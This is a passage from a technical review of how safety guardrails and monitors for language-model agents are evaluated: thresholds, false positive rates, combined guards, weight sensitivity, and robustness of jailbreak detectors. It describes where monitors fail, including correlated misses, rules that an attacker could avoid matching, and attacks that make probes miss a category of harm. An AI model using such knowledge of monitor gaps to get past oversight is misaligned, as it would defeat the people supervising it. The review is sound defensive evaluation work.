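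The developers conclude that the world model preserves the agent's history without making the guardrail too aggressive. That may be true, but the table doesn't show whether resetting the threshold would fix most of the problem. Training on risk labels is another doubtful case. Removing it cut the FPR to a quarter and lowered recall by 13 points, which could easily be a move along the same curve. (It is also unclear where that version's risk estimates come from, because training on risk labels is the stage that teaches the guardrail to make them.)

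It therefore matters whether the developers reset the threshold for each version. For the full guardrail, they took safe runs from another benchmark, SafetyDrift, recorded the highest combined score in each run, and set the threshold at a chosen quantile of those scores. They set a stricter threshold for the immediate-hazard score in the same way, then used both thresholds unchanged on ASSE-Security. According to the appendix, the ablations kept the same "calibration protocol" unless the removed part required a change.

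This probably means they recalculated the thresholds for each version on SafetyDrift. Either way, they did not match the versions' FPRs on ASSE-Security, which ranged from 2.4% to 92.0%. The ablation therefore measures discrimination together with how well a threshold from one benchmark carries over to another. A threshold that carries over well is useful in itself, since a developer may have no labelled data from where the guardrail will run. Even the full version's threshold carried over unevenly, with an FPR of 3.7% on SafetyDrift and 29.4% on AgentDojo.

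In the same paper's live test of 100 cases, agents protected by four different guardrails happened to complete the same number of harmless tasks, 47 of 52 each. DreamGuard kept the agent safe in 35 of the 48 unsafe cases, TS-Guard in 32, TRACES in 27 and AgentDoG-1.5 in 15. Because the results on harmless tasks match, this comparison is better evidence for DreamGuard than the F1 scores, although its lead over TS-Guard is only three cases. The developers report p < 0.05 for that lead. A net gap of three cases in one run could not produce that value in a paired test, so they may have pooled their three repeated runs.

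### Training that penalises misses more

Developers can also change the operating point during training. If missing a harmful item is worse than a false alarm, they can give harmful examples more weight in the training loss, the quantity that training is designed to minimise.

Suppose a model learns the true probability of harm, p, from unweighted examples. If each harmful example then counts k times, the model instead learns

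kp / (kp + 1 − p).

If training weights harmful examples k times as heavily, an item's score is at least 0.5 whenever its probability p of being harmful is at least 1/(1 + k). With k = 4, the usual threshold of 0.5 flags anything with at least a 20% chance of being harmful. The order of the items doesn't change, so the ROC curve stays the same. For guardrail A, weighting harmful examples about 4.5 times as heavily would have the same effect as adding 0.5 to every score.

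In practice, a simple model may not be able to learn the true probabilities, so the loss weights can affect which patterns it gets right. Giving more weight to more serious kinds of harm can also move them up the ranking.

Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, tested this kind of weighting on 2,000 simulated robot journeys. The models predicted whether a robot would stray from its route or come too close to an obstacle within about five seconds. Ferzana gave normal examples a weight of 1, deviations from the route a weight of 3 and near misses a weight of 11. An adaptive version also accounted for the robot's speed, its distance from obstacles and the uncertainty of its sensors. The table shows the results for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier.

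| Method | Near misses predicted | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.1% | 14.3% |
| Standard training, lower threshold | 91.8% | 23.7% |
| Fixed weights | 98.5% | 33.3% |
| Adaptive weights | 99.8% | 49.9% |

Every gain in recall came with more false alarms, so Ferzana compared the fixed and adaptive weights at similar false positive rates. She trained each model on 80% of the training journeys, chose its threshold on the other 20%, and applied that threshold once to separate test journeys. At a false positive rate of about 33%, the adaptive model predicted 98.6% of near misses and the fixed one 98.4%. She concludes that most of the adaptive model's advantage came from a more conservative operating point, meaning one that flags more journeys.

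That comparison did not include standard training, but we can use the table to calculate a lower bound on its recall. If the standard model used the lower threshold and flagged additional cases at random until its FPR reached 33.3%, it would predict at least 92.8% of near misses. So at least 7.7 of the 13.4 points gained by fixed weighting could have come from accepting more false alarms. The weights may account for some of the rest. Across all failures, however, the weights made the ranking slightly worse, with AUROC falling from 0.943 to 0.934 while recall rose from 88.1% to 97.1%.

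None of the 2,000 journeys ended in a collision, so Ferzana ran another 600 with a less careful controller, and 108 of those did. The fixed model predicted 96.6% of the collision examples at a false positive rate of 41.3%, and the adaptive model predicted 98.4% at 79.9%. Adding random flags to the fixed model until its false positive rate also reached 79.9% would catch about 98.8%, so the adaptive weights did no better on collisions than extra random flags would. Ferzana considers the fixed version more practical for most uses.

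### Combining two guards

A system with two guards can block an item if either one flags it, or only if both do. If the guards make independent errors, the combined rates are:

- Block if either flags: FPR = 1 − (1 − FPR₁)(1 − FPR₂) and FNR = FNR₁ × FNR₂.
- Block only if both flag: FPR = FPR₁ × FPR₂ and FNR = 1 − (1 − FNR₁)(1 − FNR₂).

When a second check must also approve, the direction in which each error rate can move doesn't depend on whether the two checks' errors are independent. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proves this for checks on an AI agent's work, where a fixed rule and a language model must both approve the result. Anything that passes both checks has passed the rule, so adding the model can't increase wrong approvals. It also can't reduce wrong rejections, because the rule's rejections still stand.

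The table combines two guards that each have guardrail A's error rates, an FPR of 1% and an FNR of 25%. In the last row, their false flags are independent but their misses are correlated (φ = 0.6).

| Combination | FPR | FNR | FNR of one guard at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either flags, independent errors | 2.0% | 6% | 17% |
| Both flag, independent errors | 0.01% | 44% | 76% |
| Either flags, correlated misses | 2.0% | 17.5% | 17% |

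If the two guards' errors are independent, both rules work much better than moving one guard's threshold. If the developer allowed the "either flags" pair an FPR of 1%, each guard would need a higher threshold. The pair would then have an FNR of about 11%, less than half that of one guard. Averaging the two scores would be even better, with an FNR of 3%, because it can catch requests that both guards score just below their thresholds.

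Correlation can remove the whole benefit. The share of harmful items that both guards miss is

FNR₁FNR₂ + φ√[FNR₁(1 − FNR₁)FNR₂(1 − FNR₂)].

One guard with a lower threshold would do as well as the two guards in the last row of the table, where adding the second appears to cut the FNR from 25% to 17.5%.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often guards for AI agents miss the same actions. The test included 560 actions that the guards should have blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of them. Both judges missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A layer of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4%. The rules and one of the judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

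Yang expresses this as the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate:

ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the guards' separate miss rates. Counting a referral to a human as a miss, two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules plus a judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. Those figures don't prove that the rules and the judges fail independently, and Yang's formal tests did not establish it. The rules also missed 53% of harmful actions in a set about cloud systems, which they were not written for. And nobody was trying to evade the guards, whereas an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them.

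A guard's own accuracy was a poor guide to what it added. When Yang gave the rule layer extra rules for cloud systems, the layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the extra rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

Correlated false alarms have the opposite effect. When either guard can block, FPR rises less because the guards flag many of the same benign items. *ReAP* (2026), a paper on predicting robot failures, gives enough counts to show both effects. One alarm predicts failures and another detects them. Half of the 150 runs of OpenVLA, a robot-control model, failed.

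| Combination | FPR, observed | FPR if independent | FNR, observed | FNR if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either alarm | 28.0% | 32.8% | 17.3% | 9.1% |
| Both alarms | 8.0% | 3.2% | 45.3% | 53.6% |

Adding the detector to the predictor caught four more failures but raised eight more false alarms, which is little better than raising extra alarms at random. With another control model, π₀, the detector added nine correct alarms and one false alarm, so its value depends heavily on the model it monitors.

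A matched comparison should therefore decide whether a second guard is worthwhile. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, ran one on seven monitors, including text classifiers and probes that read the protected model's internal activations. The test used 344 harmful requests that the language model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of them at an FPR of 1%.

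With each monitor's threshold set for a 1% FPR, the best pair missed 108 requests, but its combined FPR was 1.8%. At that FPR, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116, so lowering its threshold would have produced 37 of the pair's 45 extra catches. When Karne held the pairs to a 1% FPR, blocking a request when either monitor flagged it never did better than the best single monitor. Averaging the scores helped in one of the 21 pairs. In 15 of the pairs, the monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

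Requiring both guards to flag is useful when their false alarms rarely coincide. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that this rule eliminated the false positives of a guard that reads a language model's internal features, without reducing recall. But the other guard, a handwritten sentence parser, would have done just as well alone. It had no false positives, and its recall must have been 100% because the pair's was.

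### Curves that cross

Which guardrail does better in a matched comparison can depend on the FPR at which they are matched. Guardrail B from the section on threshold sweeps misses slightly fewer harmful requests than guardrail A at an FPR of 5%, but far more at 1%. Their curves cross at an FPR of about 4%, so researchers who matched them only at 5% would choose the wrong guardrail for a system that needs an FPR of 1%.

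In Karne's results, WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 on the softest wording of 647 harmful requests, and gpt-oss-safeguard had 0.86. Yet at an FPR of 1%, WildGuard flagged 54% of the requests and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 59%. Since WildGuard's AUROC is higher, it must flag more of the requests than gpt-oss-safeguard at some higher FPRs.

Researchers should therefore match at the FPR they expect to use, and preferably at a few nearby rates. Ferzana's matched result applies at an FPR of about 33%, and the two kinds of weighting could differ more at 1%.

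### Errors that move from one kind of text to another

One version may block far more of a particular kind of harmless request than another with the same overall FPR. Karne retrained the text classifier Qwen3Guard on several sets of examples, each time resetting the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat prompts. The recall figures below are for 105 indirectly worded harmful requests that the language model answered. XSTest consists of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a computer process.

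| Training examples | Recall | FPR, ordinary prompts | FPR, indirect harmless prompts | FPR, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests as first written, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 0.7% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

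Training on harmful requests in three wordings raised recall to 98% without raising the false positive rate on ordinary prompts. But the classifier flagged 16% of harmless requests that were worded indirectly, because it had seen indirect wording only in harmful requests. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings to the training data mostly fixed this but lowered recall by nine points.

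Training a classifier on more harmless examples can reduce false alarms but make it miss more harmful prompts. For the second row, Karne added 1,350 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training set. The FPR on XSTest fell from 13.7% to 9.6%, but recall fell from 42% to 3.5%. The added prompts were often indirect, so the classifier apparently learned that indirect wording was safe. Matching on ordinary traffic would show this loss of recall, but not the extra false alarms in the third row. Those appear only if researchers also measure the FPR on the kinds of harmless text the change might affect.

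### Whether to reset the threshold

An ablation that keeps the old threshold measures something different from one that sets a new threshold. Suppose guardrail A's score is the sum of two equally useful signals with independent noise, and one signal stops working, so the software replaces it with zero.

| Version | Threshold | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 2.326 | 1% | 25% |
| One signal, old threshold | 2.326 | 0.05% | 88% |
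| One signal, threshold reset | 1.645 | 1% | 58% |

If the signal fails while the guardrail is in use, the FNR rises to 88%. Operators are unlikely to recalibrate the system during an outage, so the decision about whether it needs a backup should be based on the FNR at the old threshold. Measuring the FNR after resetting the threshold would hide most of the danger. The low FPR could hide it too, because users would see fewer wrongful refusals and might think the guardrail was working better than usual.

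A developer deciding whether to build the second signal should use the result with the reset threshold, because a guardrail designed with one signal would have its own threshold. That guardrail would have an FNR of 58%, so adding the second signal lowers the FNR by 33 points. An ablation with a fixed threshold would show a difference of 63 points, but resetting the threshold recovers 30 of those points without the second signal.

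Resetting the threshold requires benign items like those the guardrail will face, and these aren't always available. The DreamGuard paper acknowledges that recalibrating on data from the target setting might improve its results.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* tests what happens to a guardrail probe when developers update the language model it reads without changing the probe or its threshold. For ordinary updates, the researchers count the probe as damaged if its false positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. For attacks that try to make the probe miss one category of harm, they require recall on that category to fall by at least ten percentage points both at the old threshold and at one reset on stored calibration data. Requiring both excludes cases in which the attack only shifted the scores and a new threshold would restore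 the lost recall.

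## What happens when the weights are varied

Many guardrails multiply several signals by weights and add up the results to get the score:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ = Σ wᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is the value of signal i for an item and wᵢ is its weight. Developers often choose the weights by judgment, so researchers test whether the results depend on that choice.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a typical weighted score, meant to detect risk that builds up over a conversation. It has three signals with weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. One signal runs from 0 to 2, another from 0 to 1, and the third can take any value, so the developers convert all three to the range from 0 to 1 before adding them up. (With these weights the AUROC is only about 0.60, and the developers use the score to study the signals rather than as their main detector.)

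Even on a common scale, a signal's weight can differ a lot from its influence. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) gives the example of a dean who weights publications, teaching and office hours equally. If publications vary far more between staff than the other two do, they decide nearly the whole ranking, and teaching has one forty-ninth of their importance. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) explains that correlation matters too, because signals that rise and fall together reinforce each other. If three signals have equal weights and equal variance, and two have a correlation of 0.8 while the third is uncorrelated with both, each of the correlated signals accounts for 39% of the score's variance and the third for 22%.

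### Rescaling and renormalisation

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number c has the same effect as moving the threshold, because

Σ (c·wᵢ)xᵢ ≥ t is the same condition as Σ wᵢxᵢ ≥ t/c.

With a threshold of 0.5, raising all the weights by 10% flags the same items as lowering the threshold to about 0.455 with the old weights. The order of the items and the ROC curve stay the same. Only a change in the ratios between the weights can reorder the items.

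Raising a single weight changes those ratios and increases scores. With a threshold of 0.5, an item with signals of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3 in the three-signal score above scores 0.47 and passes. If researchers raise the middle weight from 0.45 to 0.55, the item scores 0.53 and the guardrail flags it. If they then renormalise by dividing every weight by the new total of 1.10, so that the weights add up to 1 again, the item scores 0.48 and passes.

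A paper should state whether the researchers renormalised the weights. Even if they did, the false positive rate can change, because the extra weight may have gone to a signal that tends to be high for harmless items. To test whether the new weights separate harmful items from harmless ones better, researchers also have to reset the threshold, as in any matched comparison.

*SCI-Defense* (2026) describes a filter for text written to manipulate the rankings of LLM-based search engines. It reports both versions of the test. In one, the researchers kept the threshold at 0.55. In the other, they chose the threshold for each set of weights that gave the highest recall on validation data with an FPR of at most 1%.

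### One weight at a time or all together

The simplest test changes each weight in turn and holds the others fixed. Its results are easy to interpret, but it misses combined effects. Suppose an item scores 0.46 and two signals contribute 0.23 each. Raising either weight by 10% brings the score to 0.483, still below a threshold of 0.5. Raising both brings it to 0.506, and the guardrail flags the item.

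A one-at-a-time test leaves a larger share of the possible combinations unexplored as the number of weights grows. If three weights can each vary within a fixed range, their possible combinations form a cube, and the combinations tested all lie within the largest ball that fits inside it, which fills 52% of the cube. The equivalent figure is 16% for five weights and 0.25% for ten.

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) reviewed how researchers in many fields run such tests. Of 33 computer science papers, 21 ran a global sensitivity analysis, which varies all the inputs together, and nine varied one input at a time. Of 78 environmental science papers, 31 ran a global analysis and 22 varied one input at a time. Varying one input at a time is adequate when the effects add up. A weighted score is additive, but the decision to flag an item is not, as the example above shows.

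*MARS* (2026) uses both methods on a malware detector in which an LLM makes claims about a program and fixed rules turn the claims into a score. The researchers drew 200 random sets of weights, changing each weight by up to 50% in either direction, and refitted the threshold on development data after each draw. They also varied each weight separately over the same range. They had saved the LLM's claims, so they didn't need to call it again. Recalculating a weighted sum takes almost no computing time, so there is rarely a good reason to test only three or four sets of weights.

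With enough random draws, researchers can estimate how much each weight matters. If Y is the result, such as the FNR at an FPR of 1%, two common measures are

first-order index of wᵢ = Var(E[Y | wᵢ]) / Var(Y)

total index of wᵢ = E[Var(Y | all the other weights)] / Var(Y).

The first-order index is the share of the variation in Y that a weight explains by itself. The total index also includes the weight's interactions with other weights, so a large gap between the two means that the weight's effect depends on the others. Because both indices are shares, a weight can account for 90% of the variation in Y even when that variation is too small to matter, so a paper should also give the range of Y. The usual interpretation assumes that the weights vary independently, which is impossible if they must add up to 1. In that case, researchers can draw the raw weights independently and treat renormalisation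 as part of the calculation of Y.

A test that varies a weight of 0.40 by 10% covers 0.36 to 0.44. Removing the signal would set the weight to zero, which is outside that range, so a low index doesn't mean that the guardrail could do without the signal.

### When a flat result is guaranteed

Sometimes researchers can tell before running the test that the results will hardly change. Suppose no signal is ever negative, the threshold stays fixed, and each weight changes by at most a fraction d. An item that scored s will then score between (1 − d)s and (1 + d)s. It can cross the threshold t only if its original score was in the band

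t/(1 + d) ≤ s < t/(1 − d).

With a threshold of 0.5 and changes of up to 10%, the band runs from about 0.455 to 0.556. If 2% of the test set lies in the band, accuracy can't change by more than 2 percentage points, however good or bad the weights are. Many classifiers score most items close to 0 or 1 and few in between, so stable accuracy in such a test may reveal very little about the weights. With changes of up to 50%, the band runs from 0.333 to 1, and the limit on the change in accuracy is usually too loose to be useful.

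Renormalising changes the band only slightly, to between 0.45 and 0.55 if the signals lie between 0 and 1 and the original weights add up to 1. Resetting the threshold removes the guarantee, because an item far from the old threshold may be close to the new one.

The error rates can also change by more than the limit on accuracy. If 20 items in a test set of 1,000 (2%) are borderline, and all 20 are among the set's 100 harmful items, the FNR could move by 20 points while accuracy moved by 2. A table of changed weights should therefore include the numbers of harmful and harmless items in the band, or at least the number of decisions that changed.

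### Other causes of flatness

The weights matter less when the signals are correlated. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* calls this the flat maximum effect and gives a bound. If the signals have equal variance and no weight is negative, the correlation between any weighted sum and the plain average is at least the smallest row average of the signals' correlation matrix. For three signals with pairwise correlations of 0.8, the bound is (1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.87.

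But scores can be highly correlated and still lead to different decisions. *Pothole Risk Assessment with Geometrically Grounded Vision Language Models* (2026) puts potholes into risk categories with a weighted score. When the researchers changed each weight by 0.1, the ranking barely moved, with a rank correlation of at least 0.954 with the original. Yet between 9.5% and 43.8% of potholes changed category, always to the next one up or down. The researchers argue that road crews need only the ranking. A guardrail has to make a decision about each item, so for a guardrail the category changes would matter more. (A change of 0.1 is also larger than it may seem, since for a weight of 0.2 it is a change of 50%.)

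**Another part of the system may decide the outcome.** *SCI-Defense* combines five signs of persuasive writing in a weighted sum. The researchers tried 200 random sets of weights, and the median recall was the same as with the original weights, 89.6% on one group of attacks and 96.2% on another. After they reset the threshold for each set, 94% of the sets had a recall within one point of the original. Recall was stable mostly because the system also boosts the score of any text that contains a strong persuasive device. Most attacks get a boost value of 0.59, which is above the threshold of 0.55 whatever the weights are. Without the boost, recall was 4.2% and 4.7% at the old threshold, and 29.5% and 16.0% after a reset.

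**The metric may ignore the threshold.** Removing the boost from SCI-Defense made the filter miss most attacks but only lowered AUROC from 0.989 to 0.972, because AUROC uses no threshold. *ExpGuard* (2026), which describes a guard for agents that learn from stored experience, varies the weights in its training loss from a quarter to four times the default. It reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which also uses no threshold, and tests the threshold in a separate experiment. Equal weights gave the best ranking, but the results don't show whether different weights would need a different threshold.

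**A paper may give only a limit.** *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) describes a detector that combines three scores. Its developers varied each weight by up to 0.15 and renormalised. Accuracy stayed above 93.5% and the FPR on academic writing stayed below 7%, and they conclude that the weights lie in a "relatively flat region". Including the FPR was a good choice, but the 7% limit has to be compared with the FPR at the original weights. If the FPR rose from 3% to 6.9%, it would still be below 7%, but more than twice as many people would be falsely accused.

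A test set can also be so easy that almost any weights would do well on it. One of the studies at the end of this section has this problem.

### SciTrace's two tables

Swaminathan and colleagues tested SciTrace, their guardrail for research agents, with four sets of weights and, separately, with five blocking thresholds. The default weights are 0.4 for the request, 0.4 for the sequence of calls (compositional risk) and up to 0.2 for the call itself. Both tests used the language model Qwen2.5-72B.

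The threshold sweep with the default weights gave these results. Tool safety is the share of tool calls judged safe, and GPT-4o scored quality from 1 to 5.

| Block if the score is above | Tool safety | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94.1% | 3.63 |
| 0.4 | 93.3% | 3.68 |
| 0.5 (default) | 92.5% | 3.72 |
| 0.6 | 90.8% | 3.76 |
| 0.7 | 88.8% | 3.78 |

All the tasks in the benchmark carry some risk, so the FPR on harmless tasks can't be measured or held constant. The best available substitute is the quality of the agent's research, which should fall if a guardrail blocks too much. The next table compares each set of weights with the default weights at the same quality, interpolating linearly between the points of the sweep.

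| Weights (request / sequence / call) | Tool safety | Quality | Default weights at that quality | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33) | 89.4% | 3.69 | 93.1% | −3.7 |
| No compositional risk (0.6 / 0 / 0.4) | 86.0% | 3.74 | 91.7% | −5.7 |
| High compositional risk (0.3 / 0.6 / 0.1) | 93.1% | 3.70 | 92.9% | +0.2 |

Uniform weights did worse than the raw drop of 3.1 points suggests, because quality fell as well. Part of the reason may be the cut-off rather than the balance between the signals. By default, a dangerous sequence with no other warning sign scores exactly 0.4, just enough for SciTrace to modify the call. With uniform weights it scores only 0.33, so SciTrace would have let the call through unchanged if the cut-off stayed the same. Even lowering the weight on dangerous sequences from 0.40 to 0.39 would do this. A fairer test of uniform weights would lower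 the cut-off to 0.33.

Setting the compositional weight to zero caused the largest loss, and about 5.7 of the 6.5 points remain at equal quality. But the researchers also raised the other two weights. A harmful request with no other warning sign then scored 0.6, high enough to block the call, instead of the default 0.4, at which the call would only be modified. The result combines the loss of one signal with a stricter response to the others, and removing the signal without raising the other weights might have caused a larger loss. Swaminathan and colleagues conclude that compositional risk is the main driver of tool safety. The table supports the claim that it matters, but can't show which signal matters most because no row sets either of the other weights to zero.

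The high-risk weighting scored 93.1% on tool safety, compared with 92.5% for the default. But this result lies almost exactly on the default curve, so the default weighting with a slightly stricter threshold would probably have achieved the same score.

These comparisons depend on small differences in quality. The paper's bootstrap interval for the quality gain over SafeScientist, the system that SciTrace extends, is 0.14 to 0.30, or about 0.08 either way. That interval is for a different comparison, so it is only a rough guide to the noise here, but quality varies by only 0.15 across the whole sweep. If the quality score for uniform weights were 0.08 too low, the default weights would be only 0.4 points better at equal quality. The evidence on compositional risk is stronger, because none of the five thresholds brought the default's tool safety down to 86.0%.

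The threshold sweep shows a sign of noise. Under the published formula, no call can score between 0.6 and 0.8, so thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7 should block the same calls, yet tool safety fell by 2 points between them. The cut-off for modifying calls may have moved along with the blocking threshold, or the researchers may have rerun the agent for each threshold and got different judgments from the LLM. In that second case, chance alone can produce a 2-point gap, which is more than half the apparent loss from uniform weights.

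### Two detectors for vision-language models

Attackers can hide a jailbreak in either the text or the images given to a vision-language model. Two papers from 2025 describe jailbreak detectors that use such a model's internal activations, and each claims, based partly on AUROC, that its results are insensitive to a design choice.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) trains a small network to compress the activations, then scores a prompt by whether it is closer to known harmful examples or known harmless ones. The training loss has two weighted terms. One groups examples from the same data set (weight α, default 1), and the other pushes harmful and harmless examples apart (weight β, default 5). Because α and β are part of the loss rather than the score, trying a new pair of values requires retraining the network.

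The researchers tried eight pairs of weights but only six different ratios, because (0.5, 5) has the same ratio as (1, 10), and (1, 2.5) has the same ratio as (2, 5). Doubling both weights just doubles the loss, so two settings with the same ratio nearly repeat the same experiment. For MCD, one of the paper's two scoring methods, AUROC differed by 0.1 points between one set of matching settings and 0.7 between the other, which gives a rough idea of the noise.

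Halving β lowered MCD's AUROC from 98.8% to 97.4%, and doubling it lowered AUROC to 97.2%. The paper describes the method as robust to such changes. Halving β also lowered accuracy from 90.2% to 87.2%. If half the test set is harmful, as the paper states, the sum of the FPR and FNR rose from about 20 points to 26. The paper doesn't report either rate for this test, so a developer can't tell whether halving β would produce more false alarms or more misses. A reader can't recover the rates from accuracy and F1 either, because three of the 16 published rows have an F1 above 1/(1 + error rate), the maximum possible on a balanced test set.

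In the paper's main results, MCD's FPR varied widely between training runs while its AUROC barely changed. Over 20 runs that differed only in their random seeds, AUROC averaged 98.6% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. FPR averaged 15.2% with a standard deviation of 5.2 points and a low of 2.8%, even though the threshold was set on validation data in each run. A change in the loss weights could move the FPR just as much without visibly affecting AUROC.

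They suggest that a developer could set the threshold for an FPR below 1%, and that the high AUROC implies good recall at that threshold. A high AUROC doesn't imply this, because guardrail B from the section on threshold sweeps has a similar AUROC and misses nearly half of harmful requests at an FPR of 1%.

*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the other detector. It estimates how unsafe the prompt seems at each layer of the model, and a second network is trained to reproduce these estimates for safe prompts. The score is that network's squared error on a new prompt. The detector uses only layers where the estimates are accurate enough, which amounts to giving the other layers a weight of zero.

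When Liang and colleagues raised the required accuracy from 80% to 99%, the average AUROC stayed between 0.9993 and 0.9999 on all three models they tested. They conclude that the detector is highly robust to this setting, and leave the decision threshold out of the comparison because AUROC doesn't depend on it. But the detector's score adds up errors over the layers in use, so using fewer layers would probably lower it. A threshold chosen for one setting might therefore miss attacks under another. They report recall at an FPR of 1%, and F1 at many thresholds, but only for the default setting.

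The test set was also too easy to reveal much difference between settings. Its harmless prompts came from a benchmark called SEED-Bench, and nearly all of them scored lower than any attack. On MM-Vet2, a harder set of harmless prompts, the detector's AUROC with the default setting was between 0.968 and 0.982.

Its threshold also worked less well there. Liang and colleagues set the threshold for the model LLaVA at 0.075, using harmless prompts from a third data set. The F1 on SEED-Bench implies an FPR of about 2.4%, assuming the detector caught every attack. On MM-Vet2, harmless prompts scored 0.107 on average, which is above the threshold. No score exceeded 0.747, so at least 5% of those prompts must have been over the threshold. The true share is probably much higher, because it could be 5% only if every prompt over the threshold had the maximum score.

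## What stability under perturbation shows

Researchers often defend a guardrail by changing something about a test and showing that the results stay nearly the same. They may vary the weights, as in the previous section, retrain with another random seed, reword the prompts or collect new ones. The table lists six such perturbations, roughly from smallest to largest.

| What changes | What a stable result supports | What it leaves open |
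|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The result did not come from one lucky run | Whether the choice of test items was lucky |
| Data split | The result did not depend on which items from the pool ended up in the test set | Whether prompts from outside the pool behave the same way |
| Wording | The guardrail treats rewordings of the same items alike | Requests with a different content or framing |
| Source of the data | The guardrail also works on prompts that other people wrote or collected | Later changes to the system around the guardrail |
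| Model underneath | The old threshold still gives the intended error rates after this update | The next update, and people who try to evade the guardrail |
| Opponent who adapts | This opponent, with this much time and access, found few ways through | Opponents with more time, more access or new ideas |

A stable result in one row is weak evidence of stability in the row below it, because each test holds fixed what the next one changes. For example, a thousand random splits of one data set contain only the prompts already in that set.

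Results can also be stable but wrong. A guardrail that never flags anything gives identical results for every seed, wording and source, yet misses every harmful item. A stability figure therefore means little unless the paper also reports the FPR and FNR.

### Seeds and splits

The smallest perturbation is to run the same system again. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, a study of probes that read a language model's internal activations, Yusuf Khalid Shire and Sang-Chul Kim ran one model on two types of graphics processor to see whether the hardware affected their results. For that model, the hardware had almost no effect on the probe's FPR, changing it by at most 0.3% of its value, even though the activations were identical at only one of 17 layers.

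Changing the training seed can matter far more. The FPR of one jailbreak detector in the previous section varied widely between seeds, while its AUROC hardly changed. Papers should also state what the seed controls. In Shire and Kim's study, each of five seeds selected a different set of 3,200 prompts from 4,000 training prompts. In a neural network, the seed may also set the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

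The split matters most when a threshold depends on a few extreme scores. With 1,000 benign prompts and a target FPR of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. If the prompts are a random sample, the true FPR at that threshold will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of samples. With 5,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%. Shire and Kim, who used both sizes, randomly split their benign prompts 1,000 times into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it, to average out the variation between splits.

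### Rewording the same items

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes a paraphrase test for guardrails that check answers. A language model rewrites an answer several times, and an LLM judge discards any version that changes the meaning. The guardrail counts as perfectly robust on that answer if it gives the original and every remaining paraphrase the same label at a threshold of 0.5.

This definition doesn't include the correct label, so a guardrail that passes a harmful answer and all its paraphrases still meets it. The advantage is that nobody has to label the answers, so the developers can use the same paraphrases to train the guardrail to be more consistent. But this training could also make a wrong decision more consistent.

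In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) varied the wording around the prompt instead. He tested ten public guardrail models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were created for the study. For five of the models, he also tried seven templates, the instructions that ask the guardrail for a verdict. The table compares each model's sensitivity to the template with its accuracy on the public and new prompts.

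| Guardrail | Accuracy range over seven templates | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 1.0 points | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 1.2 points | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 3.3 points | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 6.8 points | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 20.7 points | 66.2% | 27.6% |

In Young's results, Qwen3Guard was the least sensitive to the template but lost the most accuracy on new prompts. These results don't support his suggestions that stability across templates may indicate how well a guardrail will generalise and that Qwen3Guard's stability reflects a real understanding of harm.

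### Prompts from a new source

Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the smaller share of benign prompts in the new set. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were benign, but only ten of the 145 new ones were. A guardrail that rarely flags anything would score lower on the new prompts even if its error rates stayed the same. Llama-Guard-3-8B, for example, passed 97% of all benign prompts and caught 22% of all harmful ones. Those rates would produce an accuracy of about 51% on the public prompts and 27% on the new ones. The actual figures were 51.1% and 24.8%, so the change in the share of benign prompts explains nearly all of that model's 26-point drop.

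It explains very little of Qwen3Guard's. That model judged 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly, and at most ten of those were benign, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones, a recall of 29% to 36%. The same arithmetic gives a recall of about 90% on the public prompts.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which Young describes as the best at generalising, had the smallest drop, 6.5 points. The drop was small because the model already did badly on familiar prompts. By the same arithmetic, it caught about half of the harmful prompts in both groups. It also wrongly flagged about a third of the benign prompts.

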